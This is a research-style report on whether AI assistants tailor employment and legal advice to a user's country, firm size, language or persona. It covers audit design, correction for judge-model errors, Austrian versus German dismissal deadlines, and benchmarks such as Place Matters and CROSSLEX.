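| The answer | No cue (%) | Munich bakery (%) | Cue shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites German law | 2 | 85 | +83 |
| Relies on an HR department | 78 | 76 | −2 |
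| Recommends a formal grievance | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Suggests talking to the owner or manager first | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The misfit rate for the baker is at least 76%, because at least that share of the answers rely on a department the bakery does not have. In an audit that recorded only the law, adaptation would look excellent. The default rate would not show the failure either, because it covers only questions without cues.

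### What would a good local adviser recommend?

To calculate a misfit rate, researchers need to know what the described user has and what the local rules require. Statutes can show whether a six-person firm is exempt from German dismissal protection, but not whether such a firm is likely to have a works council or whether a good adviser would begin with a letter or a conversation. Without local knowledge, researchers might treat any answer that differs from the American routine as an improvement.

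The audit therefore needs a reference standard from practitioners in each country. A panel could include employment lawyers, union advisers, works council members, HR staff and owners of small firms. They should respond to the scenarios before they see any model's reply, since a fluent reply could influence them. Where they disagree, the standard should accept several answers.

*HireWatch* (2026) tests compliance with American employment law and compares 18 models with HR professionals who did the same task. The professionals' average score, where higher means less compliant, was 1.20% when the prompt described job duties, 11.63% when it contained a company policy memo, and 1.89% when it contained both the memo and a strong instruction to comply with the law.

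Practitioners' answers therefore also depend on the prompt, so the panel must be given exactly the same wording as the models. The result also supports recruiting advisers who represent employees, because HR professionals may be used to following company policy.

Surveys can add evidence about whom people actually turn to. *Leadership, Cooperation and Conflicts in Physics* (Reimer, Burkert and colleagues, 2026) surveyed professors and research group leaders through the mailing list of the German Physical Society in late 2024. Data cleaning left 385 respondents, about 250 of whom answered questions about the people involved in one memorable conflict.

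Colleagues at the same institution became involved in about 80% of these conflicts and private contacts in 60%. Faculty management became involved in 44.7% and university management in 34.7%. HR departments, staff representatives and other specialised bodies were involved less often. About 26% of the conflicts involved professional help such as mediation or coaching, and 12% involved outside legal advice. Respondents mostly found colleagues and private contacts helpful, but their experiences with HR were mixed.

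If a model advised most German research leaders to go straight to HR, these figures would be a reason to question the advice, but they would not prove it wrong, because people do not always turn to the person best placed to help. Respondents chose a conflict they found particularly serious, important or typical, and Reimer and colleagues could not tell whether people with certain experiences were more likely to take part. The survey also covers leaders, whereas a doctoral student in conflict with a professor may need a more independent body. Workplaces outside research, such as a bakery or a car factory, would need their own data.

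### Translation, hidden instructions and follow-up questions

Translating a scenario can change its meaning. "Grievance" usually becomes *Beschwerde* in German, which can mean either a complaint about a meal or a formal complaint under the Works Constitution Act. A second translator can reveal such changes by translating the German text back into English. Native speakers should also write some scenarios from scratch, since even a faithful translation may not sound like something a German employee would write.

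Simple checks can reveal the worst translation errors. Didenko and colleagues compared the length of each English item with its Russian translation. The Russian text had 0.89 times as many words on average, but five items were far outside the normal range, including one with a ratio of 0.31 that may have lost part of the scenario.

Varying the user's language and country separately distinguishes their effects. If a model recommends a works council to a German-speaking user in Munich, it may be responding to the language or to the city. Comparing its advice to an English-speaking user in Munich with its advice to a German-speaking user in Leeds would show which one matters.

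Because hidden instructions from the provider are harder to control, researchers should test both the developer version and the consumer app, connecting from several countries and with memory of earlier chats switched off. They should record the date and model version, because the company can change the model or the instructions without notice. The results then describe the product on those dates, not the model alone.

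Researchers should run the same prompts with web search off and on, because search can increase American framing as well as reduce it. They should also save the pages the model cites. If an answer to a user in Leeds relies on American law, these pages will help to show whether the model took that law from an American source or supplied it without one.

Measuring only the first reply also misrepresents assistants that ask questions. If a model asks, "Which country are you in, and how big is the company?", the researchers can answer from a prepared description and label the advice that follows. The question-and-answer format that Malaviya and colleagues used would suit this well. For models that don't ask, a scripted second message such as "What should I do first?" would show whether a firm assumption follows a cautious first reply.

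### How many independent answers are there?

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer per prompt is not enough. But five answers to one scenario provide much less information than one answer to each of five scenarios. If the single scenario suggests a large employer, all five answers may mention HR for that reason.

Didenko and colleagues had most of their models answer each of 225 items 30 times. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely continuation, and the repeated answers hardly varied. Counting these answers as independent would have raised the sample from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors, which measure uncertainty, too small by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30).

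Usually the answers to one scenario are similar but not identical. A standard formula for the loss of information, the design effect, is

$$1 + \rho(m-1),$$

where *m* is the number of answers per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 60 scenarios, five answers each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The 300 answers are worth about 300 / 4.2 = 71 independent ones.

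Money is better spent on more scenarios than on many repeats. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. A few repeats are still useful for finding advice that appears in, say, one answer out of five. These repeats should use the product's normal temperature setting, because that is what users get.

Translations and cue variants of one scenario should also be analysed as one cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for clusters of related questions, such as one question in several languages. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), clustered standard errors were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored the clusters.

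For a cue shift, the simplest solution is to calculate the shift within each scenario and average the results. If the shifts in 60 scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average is 30 / √60 = 3.9 points, and the 95% margin is about 7.6 points either way. The audit could reliably detect a shift of 20 points but not one of 5. Sixty scenarios also exceed the minimum of about 50 clusters that Didenko and colleagues cite for this kind of analysis.

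### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People cannot easily label 43,200 answers, so most audits of this size would use another model as the judge. The judge's raw count will be wrong in a predictable direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge recognises 90% of true cases but also flags 30% of the others. With those error rates, if 10% of answers really rely on HR, the judge will flag 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 30% = 36% of all answers.

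With these error rates, the judge's figure is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. The errors also shrink the measured cue shifts. If mentioning a six-person firm cut reliance on HR from 80% to 20%, the judge's figures would fall from 78% to 42%. The measured shift would be 36 points instead of 60, making the model seem much less responsive to the cue than it is.

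Lee and colleagues correct the rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that the judge flags, here 0.9. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly does not flag, here 0.7. An observed rate of 36% therefore corresponds to a true rate of (0.36 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 10%.

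A shorter version uses precision, the share of flagged answers that the judge flagged correctly. Multiplying the observed rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases:

$$\text{true rate} \approx \text{observed rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Ceron and colleagues found that 9.13% of answers written without web search failed their test for US bias. Their main text reports a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.75 for the judge that graded the answers, which would put the true rate at 9.13% × 0.87 / 0.75 = 10.6%. But those figures cover all the criteria together, including sycophancy and dangerous information. They also conflict with the appendix, which reports 0.80 and 0.84 for this judge, and 0.87 and 0.75 for another judge the researchers rejected.

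The figures for US bias alone are lower still. The formula requires precision and recall for failures, but the published values appear to be averages over failures and passes. All the published scores for this criterion can be reproduced by one breakdown of the 31 checked answers, in which the judge caught four of five real failures and wrongly flagged four passes. Its precision for failures would then be 4 / 8 = 0.50 and its recall 4 / 5 = 0.80.

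| Accuracy figures used | Precision | Recall | Corrected rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, main text | 0.87 | 0.75 | 10.6 |
| All criteria, appendix | 0.80 | 0.84 | 8.7 |
| US bias, as published | 0.72 | 0.82 | 8.0 |
| US bias, failures only (reconstructed) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Even the last row is unreliable. In the reconstruction, the judge wrongly flagged 4 of 26 good answers, or 15%. At that rate it would have flagged more than 9.13% of the answers even if none had failed, and Lee and colleagues' formula gives an impossible failure rate of −10%. The checked sample is too small to correct the result. In Lee and colleagues' example, with an observed rate of 30%, about 200 human-labelled answers are needed to narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 points.

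*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample (the answers to be checked) in the same way as the main sample. Precision depends on how common failures are, so a validation sample with extra failures gives the wrong correction. For a workplace audit, this means including every country, organisation size and language in the validation sample.

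Judges can also be more accurate for one model than for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with an index that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one model's correction to both could make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. Each model therefore needs its own checked sample. Each language very probably does too, since a judge may recognise "HR department" more reliably than the German *Personalabteilung*.

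Conversations with several turns are harder to judge. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of assistants that handle transactions over several turns, the judge caught only about 20% of the known failure patterns, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true rate from zero flags, so people would have to read a random sample of the conversations the judge had passed. They would also have to measure the judge's accuracy on the same unit as the reported rate. A judge that reliably spots a single bad reply may still miss an assumption that builds up over four replies, such as the existence of an HR department that the user never mentioned.

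## Does naming the country get the user the right law?

Naming the country does not guarantee the right law, because a model can still misstate that country's law. The more familiar problem is applying the wrong country's law, which can make Austrian employees lose a claim. According to The Local, an English-language news site, an employee in Austria generally has two weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, while the standard limit in Germany is three weeks. If an employee in Linz receives a dismissal on 2 November 2026, the Austrian deadline is 16 November and the German one would be 23 November. If an assistant gives the German deadline and the employee files on 20 November, the claim is four days late.

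The Local was reporting a warning from the chamber of labour for Lower Austria, a public body that advises and represents employees. In an August 2026 press release, AK Niederösterreich's *Im ersten Halbjahr 2026* (2026), the chamber's president, Markus Wieser, called confusing German with Austrian employment law a very common error of AI tools. The release adds that the two countries have different deadlines for making claims, but it doesn't give the deadlines, count the wrong answers or describe anyone who lost a claim. The Local added the two- and three-week figures. The warning therefore describes a risk advisers see in their work, but nobody has measured how often it causes a loss. Lawyers and consumer advisers told the regional news outlet MeinBezirk much the same in November (*ChatGPT statt Anwalt*, 2026).

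The statutes support The Local's figures, but the deadline depends on the works council. If a workplace should have a council but has none, employees have two weeks from receiving the dismissal to challenge it, according to JUSLINE's *§ 107 ArbVG Anfechtung durch den Arbeitnehmer*, an online copy of the Austrian rule. If there is a council and it expressly objected to the dismissal, it has one week to sue at the employee's request, according to the section on works councils, also on JUSLINE. If it doesn't sue, the employee has two more weeks. These two periods add up to three weeks, so an answer of "three weeks" would be roughly right in this case, though by accident.

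Germany's works councils play a different part in dismissals. The dismissal protection act, in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit text, lets an employee take an objection to the works council within a week. If the council agrees with the objection, it must try to settle the matter with the employer. The employee still has to sue within three weeks of receiving the written dismissal.

Other legal differences can increase the harm from a wrong deadline. The Local reports that an Austrian employer can generally dismiss someone orally and without giving a reason, while German law requires written notice and, in many workplaces, a justification. An assistant that applies German law might tell a worker in Austria that an oral dismissal is invalid, and the worker might then do nothing while the two weeks run out. A worker in Germany who is given the Austrian rules might give up a good case because the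 dismissal appears valid.

### Selecting the law and knowing it

A model has to select a jurisdiction and then know its law. As Wang and Suresh point out, most research on legal assistance starts from a known setting, so it tests only the second step. Naming the country mainly helps the model select the jurisdiction.

Let *s* be the probability that the model applies the right country's law, and *k* the probability that it then states the rule correctly. Let *c* be the probability that an answer based on another country's law happens to be right anyway, because the two countries share the rule. Then

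$$P(\text{right answer}) = sk + (1-s)c.$$

Suppose a model selects the right country half the time (*s* = 0.5) and the wrong country's law gives the right answer 30% of the time (*c* = 0.3). If the model is 90% accurate on the right country's law (*k* = 0.9), it answers correctly 60% of the time. Naming the country raises this to 90%, assuming the model then always selects the right one. If the model is 40% accurate on that law (*k* = 0.4), naming the country raises the rate only from 35% to 40%.

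Naming the country could make the answer worse. If two neighbouring countries share most of their rules (*c* = 0.6) and the model is unreliable on the smaller one's law (*k* = 0.4), naming the smaller country lowers the rate from 50% to 40%. These numbers are invented, and no one appears to have measured *s*, *k* and *c* together for employment law.

A wrong answer does not always show whether the model applied another country's law or misstated the right one. MeinBezirk reports a case from the Vienna Chamber of Labour in which an employee wanted to leave a job quickly and an AI tool recommended quitting at once without notice. Austrian law allows that only for a special reason. German law also requires one, so the tool probably had not confused the two countries. The advice would usually be fine under American at-will employment, so the tool may have applied American law, in which case mentioning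 Austria could have helped. It may also have applied Austrian law and got it wrong. MeinBezirk does not report whether the employee had mentioned Austria.

Models can get the law badly wrong even when the question names the exact statute. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super on the data protection laws of the EU and Saudi Arabia. The models gave the right article for 94% to 100% of direct questions about the EU law, but for only 6.5% to 40% of those about the Saudi law. They seldom answered that they didn't know, and 60% to 77% of their Saudi answers cited a wrong or non-existent article. The study is small, with 372 answers, and does not cover employment law or the strongest models of 2026.

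### The same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know the law of some places better than that of others. They took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 of them about employment, and rewrote each as a short scenario without local terms. They then set every scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn, each time asking the model to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it.

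The models were late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two qualified lawyers looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the models' summaries. A summary with a small error, such as the wrong subsection, counted as a minor hallucination, and one that misdescribed the law counted as a major one. The table gives the percentage of answers with hallucinations.

| Place named | All topics, any | All topics, major | Employment, any | Employment, major |
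|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 | 43 | 28 |
| London | 55 | 37 | 48 | 33 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 | 41 | 33 |

Across all topics combined, the models did best on Los Angeles and worst on Sydney. GPT-4o's rate of major hallucinations was 13% for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney. The employment answers did not follow this order. Of the 75 employment answers for each place, 32 contained a hallucination for Los Angeles, 36 for London and 31 for Sydney, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Employment also had the lowest hallucination rate of the four topics.

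The Sydney results suggest why models did better on employment questions. Employment disputes there mostly fall under the Fair Work Act, a national law, and 39% of the answers that cited it contained a hallucination. Tenancy is governed by New South Wales state law, and all 32 answers that cited the state's tenancy act contained a hallucination. Larger jurisdictions probably produce more web pages about their laws, so models see more of them in training. Curran and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not inspect the training data. If they are right, models are more likely both to lack knowledge of Austrian law and to apply German law instead, since Austria has only slightly more people than New South Wales, and Germany is much larger and uses the same legal vocabulary.

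The lawyers checked the cited law and its summary, not the answer to the user's question, so these percentages do not measure how often users would receive bad advice. A model can give the right notice period while citing the wrong subsection. Gemini's rate also depends on how its answers were counted. It replied that no written law applied in 75 of its 300 answers, and these counted as free of hallucinations. Without them, its rate rises from 53% to 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

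No one appears to have published a repeat of this test with newer models. Their rates could be much lower, and the differences between places may have changed too.

### Asking the same question ten times

Curran and colleagues also found a warning sign users can look for. They gave each model every question ten times and counted how often its most common answer recurred word for word. The more often it recurred, the lower the hallucination rate, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o alone, at −0.60.

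The correlation compares groups of answers that recur equally often, so it is a much less certain guide to any single answer. But an employee who asks about a deadline in three new chats and gets two different numbers has good reason to distrust both. Different wording alone matters less, since consumer apps vary their phrasing.

Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the advice is right. A model that always treats questions in German as questions about Germany could answer "three weeks" ten times out of ten, even when the user is in another country. Repeating a question can show that the model is unsure of a rule, but not that it has confidently assumed the wrong country. *Place Matters* always named the place in its prompts, so it did not test whether repetition can check the model's choice of country.

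### Chinese labour law

Employment law can be difficult for a model even when only one country is involved. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 systems on 12 types of Chinese dispute, including wage claims, severance pay, work injuries and non-compete agreements. Its 12 tasks range from reciting statutes and answering exam questions to predicting compensation and analysing cases.

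A model that Lan and colleagues built for labour law scored 0.68. The best general-purpose model scored 0.61, and earlier Chinese legal models scored about 0.29. The benchmark combines several measures, including exam accuracy, overlap with a statute's exact wording and grades from OpenAI's o1 model, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the advice was right. The earlier legal models probably scored low partly because of their size and age. Most systems of this kind, such as ChatLaw and Lawyer-LLaMA, have 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

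Some of the tasks test knowledge that an adviser used to another country's system would lack. One question asks for an article of China's law on labour mediation and arbitration. If an employer breaks a mediated agreement to pay overdue wages, this article lets the worker take the agreement to court and apply for a payment order. An answer that names China but only suggests contacting HR and a lawyer would leave out this remedy. The benchmark covers only China, so it cannot show whether models know Chinese labour law less well than American or German labour law.

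### Keeping three legal systems apart

Newer models do extremely well on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the law of China, California and Germany. It applies the three legal systems to identical facts in five fields of law, including employment. The headline scores combine all five fields.

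One scenario involves a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. The benchmark tests such differences in three ways:

- The question names one jurisdiction and the model chooses the right conclusion.
- The model chooses the option that gives the right conclusions for all three jurisdictions together.
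- The model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six large models. In the last task, an answer counted as correct only if all three assignments were correct. The citation scores, out of 100, combine how many of the cited provisions were correct with how many of the required provisions the model cited.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Joint option | Assigning each conclusion | Citations, joint option | Citations, assigning |
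|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 39.3 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 52.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 49.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 41.2 | 27.4 |

Adding jurisdictions lowered the models' scores when they had to assign the conclusions to jurisdictions themselves, but not when they could choose a ready-made combination. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right rules without reliably connecting each one to its legal system.

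That conclusion is convincing for Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, whose citations stayed about as good while their assignments got worse. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose citation scores fell by about half on the last task even though the benchmark scores citations separately from answers. GPT-5.6 also tended to get all three assignments right or all three wrong. It was right on 47.6% of the Chinese assignments, 46.6% of the Californian and 50.7% of the German, and on all three together in 43.7% of cases. If these figures cover the same questions, at least 42% of its answers had every assignment wrong. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% on single jurisdictions, so confusion about the law is unlikely to explain that many errors. Many of its answers may have been incomplete or in a format that the scoring program could not read.

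The near-perfect scores for one named jurisdiction should also be discounted somewhat. Before lawyers reviewed the questions, Yang and colleagues kept only those for which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. This removes unclear questions, but also many that models find hard. The test also provides a list of possible answers, which real users don't have.

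The difference between selecting the right jurisdiction and knowing its law is clearer in smaller models. With the jurisdiction named, Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of the Chinese questions correctly but only 57.1% of the German ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 96.1% and 72.7%. The percentages are consistent with 77 test questions per jurisdiction, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, though results for employment alone would rest on far fewer questions.

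Most employees ask about one country, so the single-jurisdiction task is closest to their situation. The assignment task matters when an assistant compares several countries, as models often do when the user names none. It also matters to someone who lives in Germany and works remotely for a Californian company. An answer can include both the German rule and the Californian rule but say that each applies in the other place.

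Even on single-jurisdiction questions, citations were much weaker than answers. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% for its answers and 60.0 for its citations, and the best citation score of any model was 67.9. The Local's advice to ask for Austrian sources and then open them is sensible, because a model that gets the rule right may still cite a provision that does not support it. Giving models retrieved legal texts improved some answers in CrossLex but did little to raise the combined score for answers and citations.

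The models in this benchmark date from July 2026 or earlier, and no results for later ones appear to have been published.

### What changes when a user names a US state?

Naming a place can also make a model more likely to give specific advice. Escher and colleagues audited 23 chatbots, running every conversation with and without a statement of the user's state, such as "We live in Ohio." They counted an answer as legal advice if it applied the law to the user's own situation instead of explaining it in general terms. Naming the state raised the share of such answers in 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

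The audit tests the effect of naming a state, not a country. Many of the conversations reveal the country without the extra sentence, for example by mentioning an American immigration process. A user who names Austria gives the model much more new information, so the effect could be larger. The audit covers immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, but not employment.

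Part of the increase may come from the labelling. Another language model labelled the answers, and its instructions treated the use of a user's own details as a sign of legal advice. The labelling model may therefore be more likely to count an answer as legal advice if it mentions Ohio, even if the substance is the same. Human and model labels agreed only moderately (kappa about 0.6), though labelling errors would have to be biased in one direction to produce the same result in 21 models.

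Escher and colleagues do not report whether naming the state changed how often models referred users to a lawyer, and they did not measure whether it made the advice more accurate. More specific advice helps if the model knows the state's law. If it doesn't, the user gets a specific but wrong answer instead of a vague one, and the problem is harder to recognise.

The audit is more current than *Place Matters*. It covers models from Llama 2 (2023) to the version of OpenAI's chat-latest available in October 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models gave legal advice more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's, a smaller model from 2025. Anthropic had meanwhile revised the document that guides its models' behaviour, removing an instruction to avoid giving specific legal advice. The difference between these two models is about eight times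 the median effect of naming the state, so a developer's policy may affect how specific the advice is more than the user's location does.

Four lawyers also reviewed ten conversations each in their own fields and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for facts they needed, of which the country is only one. For the dismissed employee in Linz, an adviser would also need to know when the dismissal arrived and whether the workplace has a works council that objected. The size of the firm matters too, because Austrian law provides for works councils only in establishments with at least five employees who can vote. The two-week rule for workplaces that lack a required council therefore does not apply to a bakery with three employees, and an assistant that quoted the rule accurately would still give the wrong advice, despite having chosen the right country.

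## Do personas and descriptions of the organisation change the advice?

Describing the organisation or giving the model a persona changes its answers, but often only slightly and not always for the better. One user might mention working for a nine-person start-up. Another might begin with a persona prompt such as "Act as an experienced HR director", which tells the model to answer as, or for, a particular kind of person. These details can change the advice's vocabulary, recommended steps or priorities. The table shows invented examples for an employee whose colleague keeps missing deadlines.

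| What changes | No description | Start-up of nine people |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Tell your line manager" | "Tell your founder" |
| Recommended steps | Report the problem to HR | Ask both founders for a short meeting |
| Underlying priorities | Build a record in case of a dispute | Keep a good relationship with someone at the next desk |

Changes in vocabulary are the easiest to notice and the least useful. A reply can mention founders and funding rounds and still refer the employee to an HR department that does not exist. Priorities are harder to observe because one step can serve several aims. For example, an employee might keep notes to support a legal claim or to stay calm and specific in a conversation. Researchers have measured priorities and stated values much more often than recommended steps.

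### Strategy advice for start-ups and multinationals

The largest test of company descriptions concerns business strategy. For a *Harvard Business Review* article, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made models choose between two options in each of seven decisions:

- explore new markets or get more from the existing business
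- centralise decisions or leave them to local managers
- aim for short-term or long-term results
- compete with other companies or collaborate with them
- pursue radical or incremental innovation
- offer something distinctive (differentiation) or compete on cost
- replace employees with technology (automation) or use it to help them do more (augmentation)

Romasanta and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5 (through OpenAI's developer interface) make each choice 50 times. The models leaned the same way on most of the decisions, strongly preferring differentiation, augmentation and long-term results. The researchers call this attraction to fashionable ideas "trendslop". The models differed substantially only on whether to explore new markets.

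They then ran two larger experiments on ChatGPT alone, each with more than 15,000 trials. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) wrongly implies that the 15,000 trials covered all seven models.

One experiment gave ChatGPT descriptions of different organisations, including large multinationals, tech start-ups, banks, healthcare organisations, nonprofits, a traditional construction company and a Chinese firm. The descriptions ranged from a mention of the industry to a detailed account. On average, adding a description changed the share of answers in which ChatGPT chose its usual option by 11%, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. Detailed descriptions weakened ChatGPT's preferences, but it still tended to choose the same options.

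The other experiment varied the prompt by reversing the order of the options, telling ChatGPT "you are the manager", asking for pros and cons, or promising a reward for success. None of these changes reduced the preference for differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. The other five preferences generally moved by 22%, again in both directions, but most of this came from the order of the options. Reversing it made ChatGPT 19% less likely to choose the option it usually chose. The article gives no separate figure for the manager persona.

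### Is a small shift a mistake?

Romasanta and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT can appear to tailor its advice while steering every company towards the same few ideas. Their experiment shows that these preferences are persistent, but not how often they are wrong, because the researchers had no agreed right answer for each company.

Suppose a model recommends differentiation in 88% of answers when it knows nothing about the company, in 99% for a start-up and in 77% for a construction firm. The average shift is only 11 percentage points, but the model could be right to favour differentiation for both companies and to be less sure about the construction firm. A company's size might even be a reason for the advice to stay the same. A six-person joinery can rarely match a furniture factory's costs, so offering something distinctive may be the right strategy for it and for most other very small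 firms. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs. This shows that differentiation is not always best, but not that it was wrong for the companies in the test.

The effect of option order is better evidence of error, because detecting it requires no answer key. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of answers that choose a given option when it comes first and when it comes second. If each company has one right answer, the error rate averaged over the two orders is at least

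$$\frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2}.$$

The article does not say whether its 19% is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. If it is in percentage points, at least 9.5% of the answers to those five decisions were wrong, whichever options were right. This result also shows why a larger shift is not necessarily better, since advice should not depend on the order in which the options are listed.

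Forcing a choice probably exaggerated the preferences too. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended doing both. Romasanta and colleagues consider this a trap, because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. In a workplace dispute, though, combining options is often sensible, since an employee can keep notes and still talk to the manager.

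A better test would use companies for which experienced strategists agree on the answer. For example, a quarry that sells ordinary gravel and has the lowest costs in its region should probably compete on price. If a model repeatedly recommended differentiation for that quarry, this preference would clearly be a mistake.

### Answering as someone from another country

The persona that researchers have studied most is cultural prompting, which instructs a model to answer as someone from a named country or culture would. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models the 24-question survey behind Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. Each model completed the survey 50 times with no country in the prompt and 50 times for each of six countries.

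They measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the differences on the six dimensions:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{6} |x_i - h_i|,$$

where $x_i$ is the model's score on a dimension and $h_i$ is the country's. They called a total of up to 90 points, or 15 per dimension, a strong match.

When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 points away and Claude Opus 4 was 114. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries.

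Cultural prompting brought seven of the models closer to the named countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved further away in five of six cases. Mistral Large, which started furthest away, improved most. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, or 23.6%. The paper reports 30.87% because it divides the reduction by the final total, not the initial one. Its figures for GPT-5 (16.7%), DeepSeek-V3 (15.7%), Claude Opus 4 (12.8%), GPT-4 (6.3%) and GPT-4.1 (3.7%) may be too high for the same reason.

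The table shows the results by country, for which the printed totals and percentages agree where both are available.

| Country in the prompt | Change in the eight models' total distance from it (%) |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3 |
| Japan | −19.1 |
| China | −17.2 |
| United States | −13.2 |
| Iran | +3.5 |
| France | +13.6 |

When the models answered as French people, their answers moved away from France's scores and towards America's. All eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. This may be because Hofstede's scores for France combine strong individualism with a high acceptance of hierarchy, while the models gave democratic countries low scores for acceptance of hierarchy. Their answers may have reflected a typical Western democracy instead of France.

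### Does writing in the local language help?

Naming the country seems to help more than writing in its language. A related study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), tested six models in English and Simplified Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer for the United States or China. The table gives the six models' combined distance from each country.

| Language | Country named | Distance from the US | Distance from China |
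|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 655 | 1,350 |
| English | The one being compared | 682 | 948 |
| Chinese | None | 868 | 1,145 |
| Chinese | The one being compared | 855 | 1,059 |

Switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' distance from China by 15.2%, while naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 29.8%. Naming China in a Chinese prompt worked less well than naming it in an English one. Even in the best of these cases, the models remained an average of 26 points from China on each dimension.

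The results differed widely between models. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under all six conditions, although a Chinese company made them. GPT-4.1 matched China closely when the survey was in Chinese and the prompt named no country, whereas GPT-4o came closest to China when an English prompt named China. GPT-5 moved towards China but remained far from matching it.

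*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about language. It tested ten models on 63 survey questions for 11 countries, each paired with a language. Asking a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of people in that country than using the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

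The study's preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), shows that the models' answers varied between countries nearly as much as people's did on average. It measures this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the answers by their mean. Across 39 questions from the World Values Survey, the figure averaged 0.21 for people and 0.18 for models that answered in English from each country's perspective. But the models' answers often varied on different questions than people's did. On whether abortion is justifiable, the figure was 0.45 for people and at most 0.18 for the models. The researchers ran these tests in late 2024 and April 2025, so newer models may do better.

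*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three kinds of prompt on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The prompts state the user's country, give the model a persona from that country, or ask about people there in the third person. The country cues often changed these newer models' answers substantially, but the changes still didn't always bring them closer to those of real respondents. The differences between these prompts matter for workplace advice because an employee in São Paulo wants advice that will work there, which may not be what a typical Brazilian would say in a survey.

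### Why survey answers can change when advice does not

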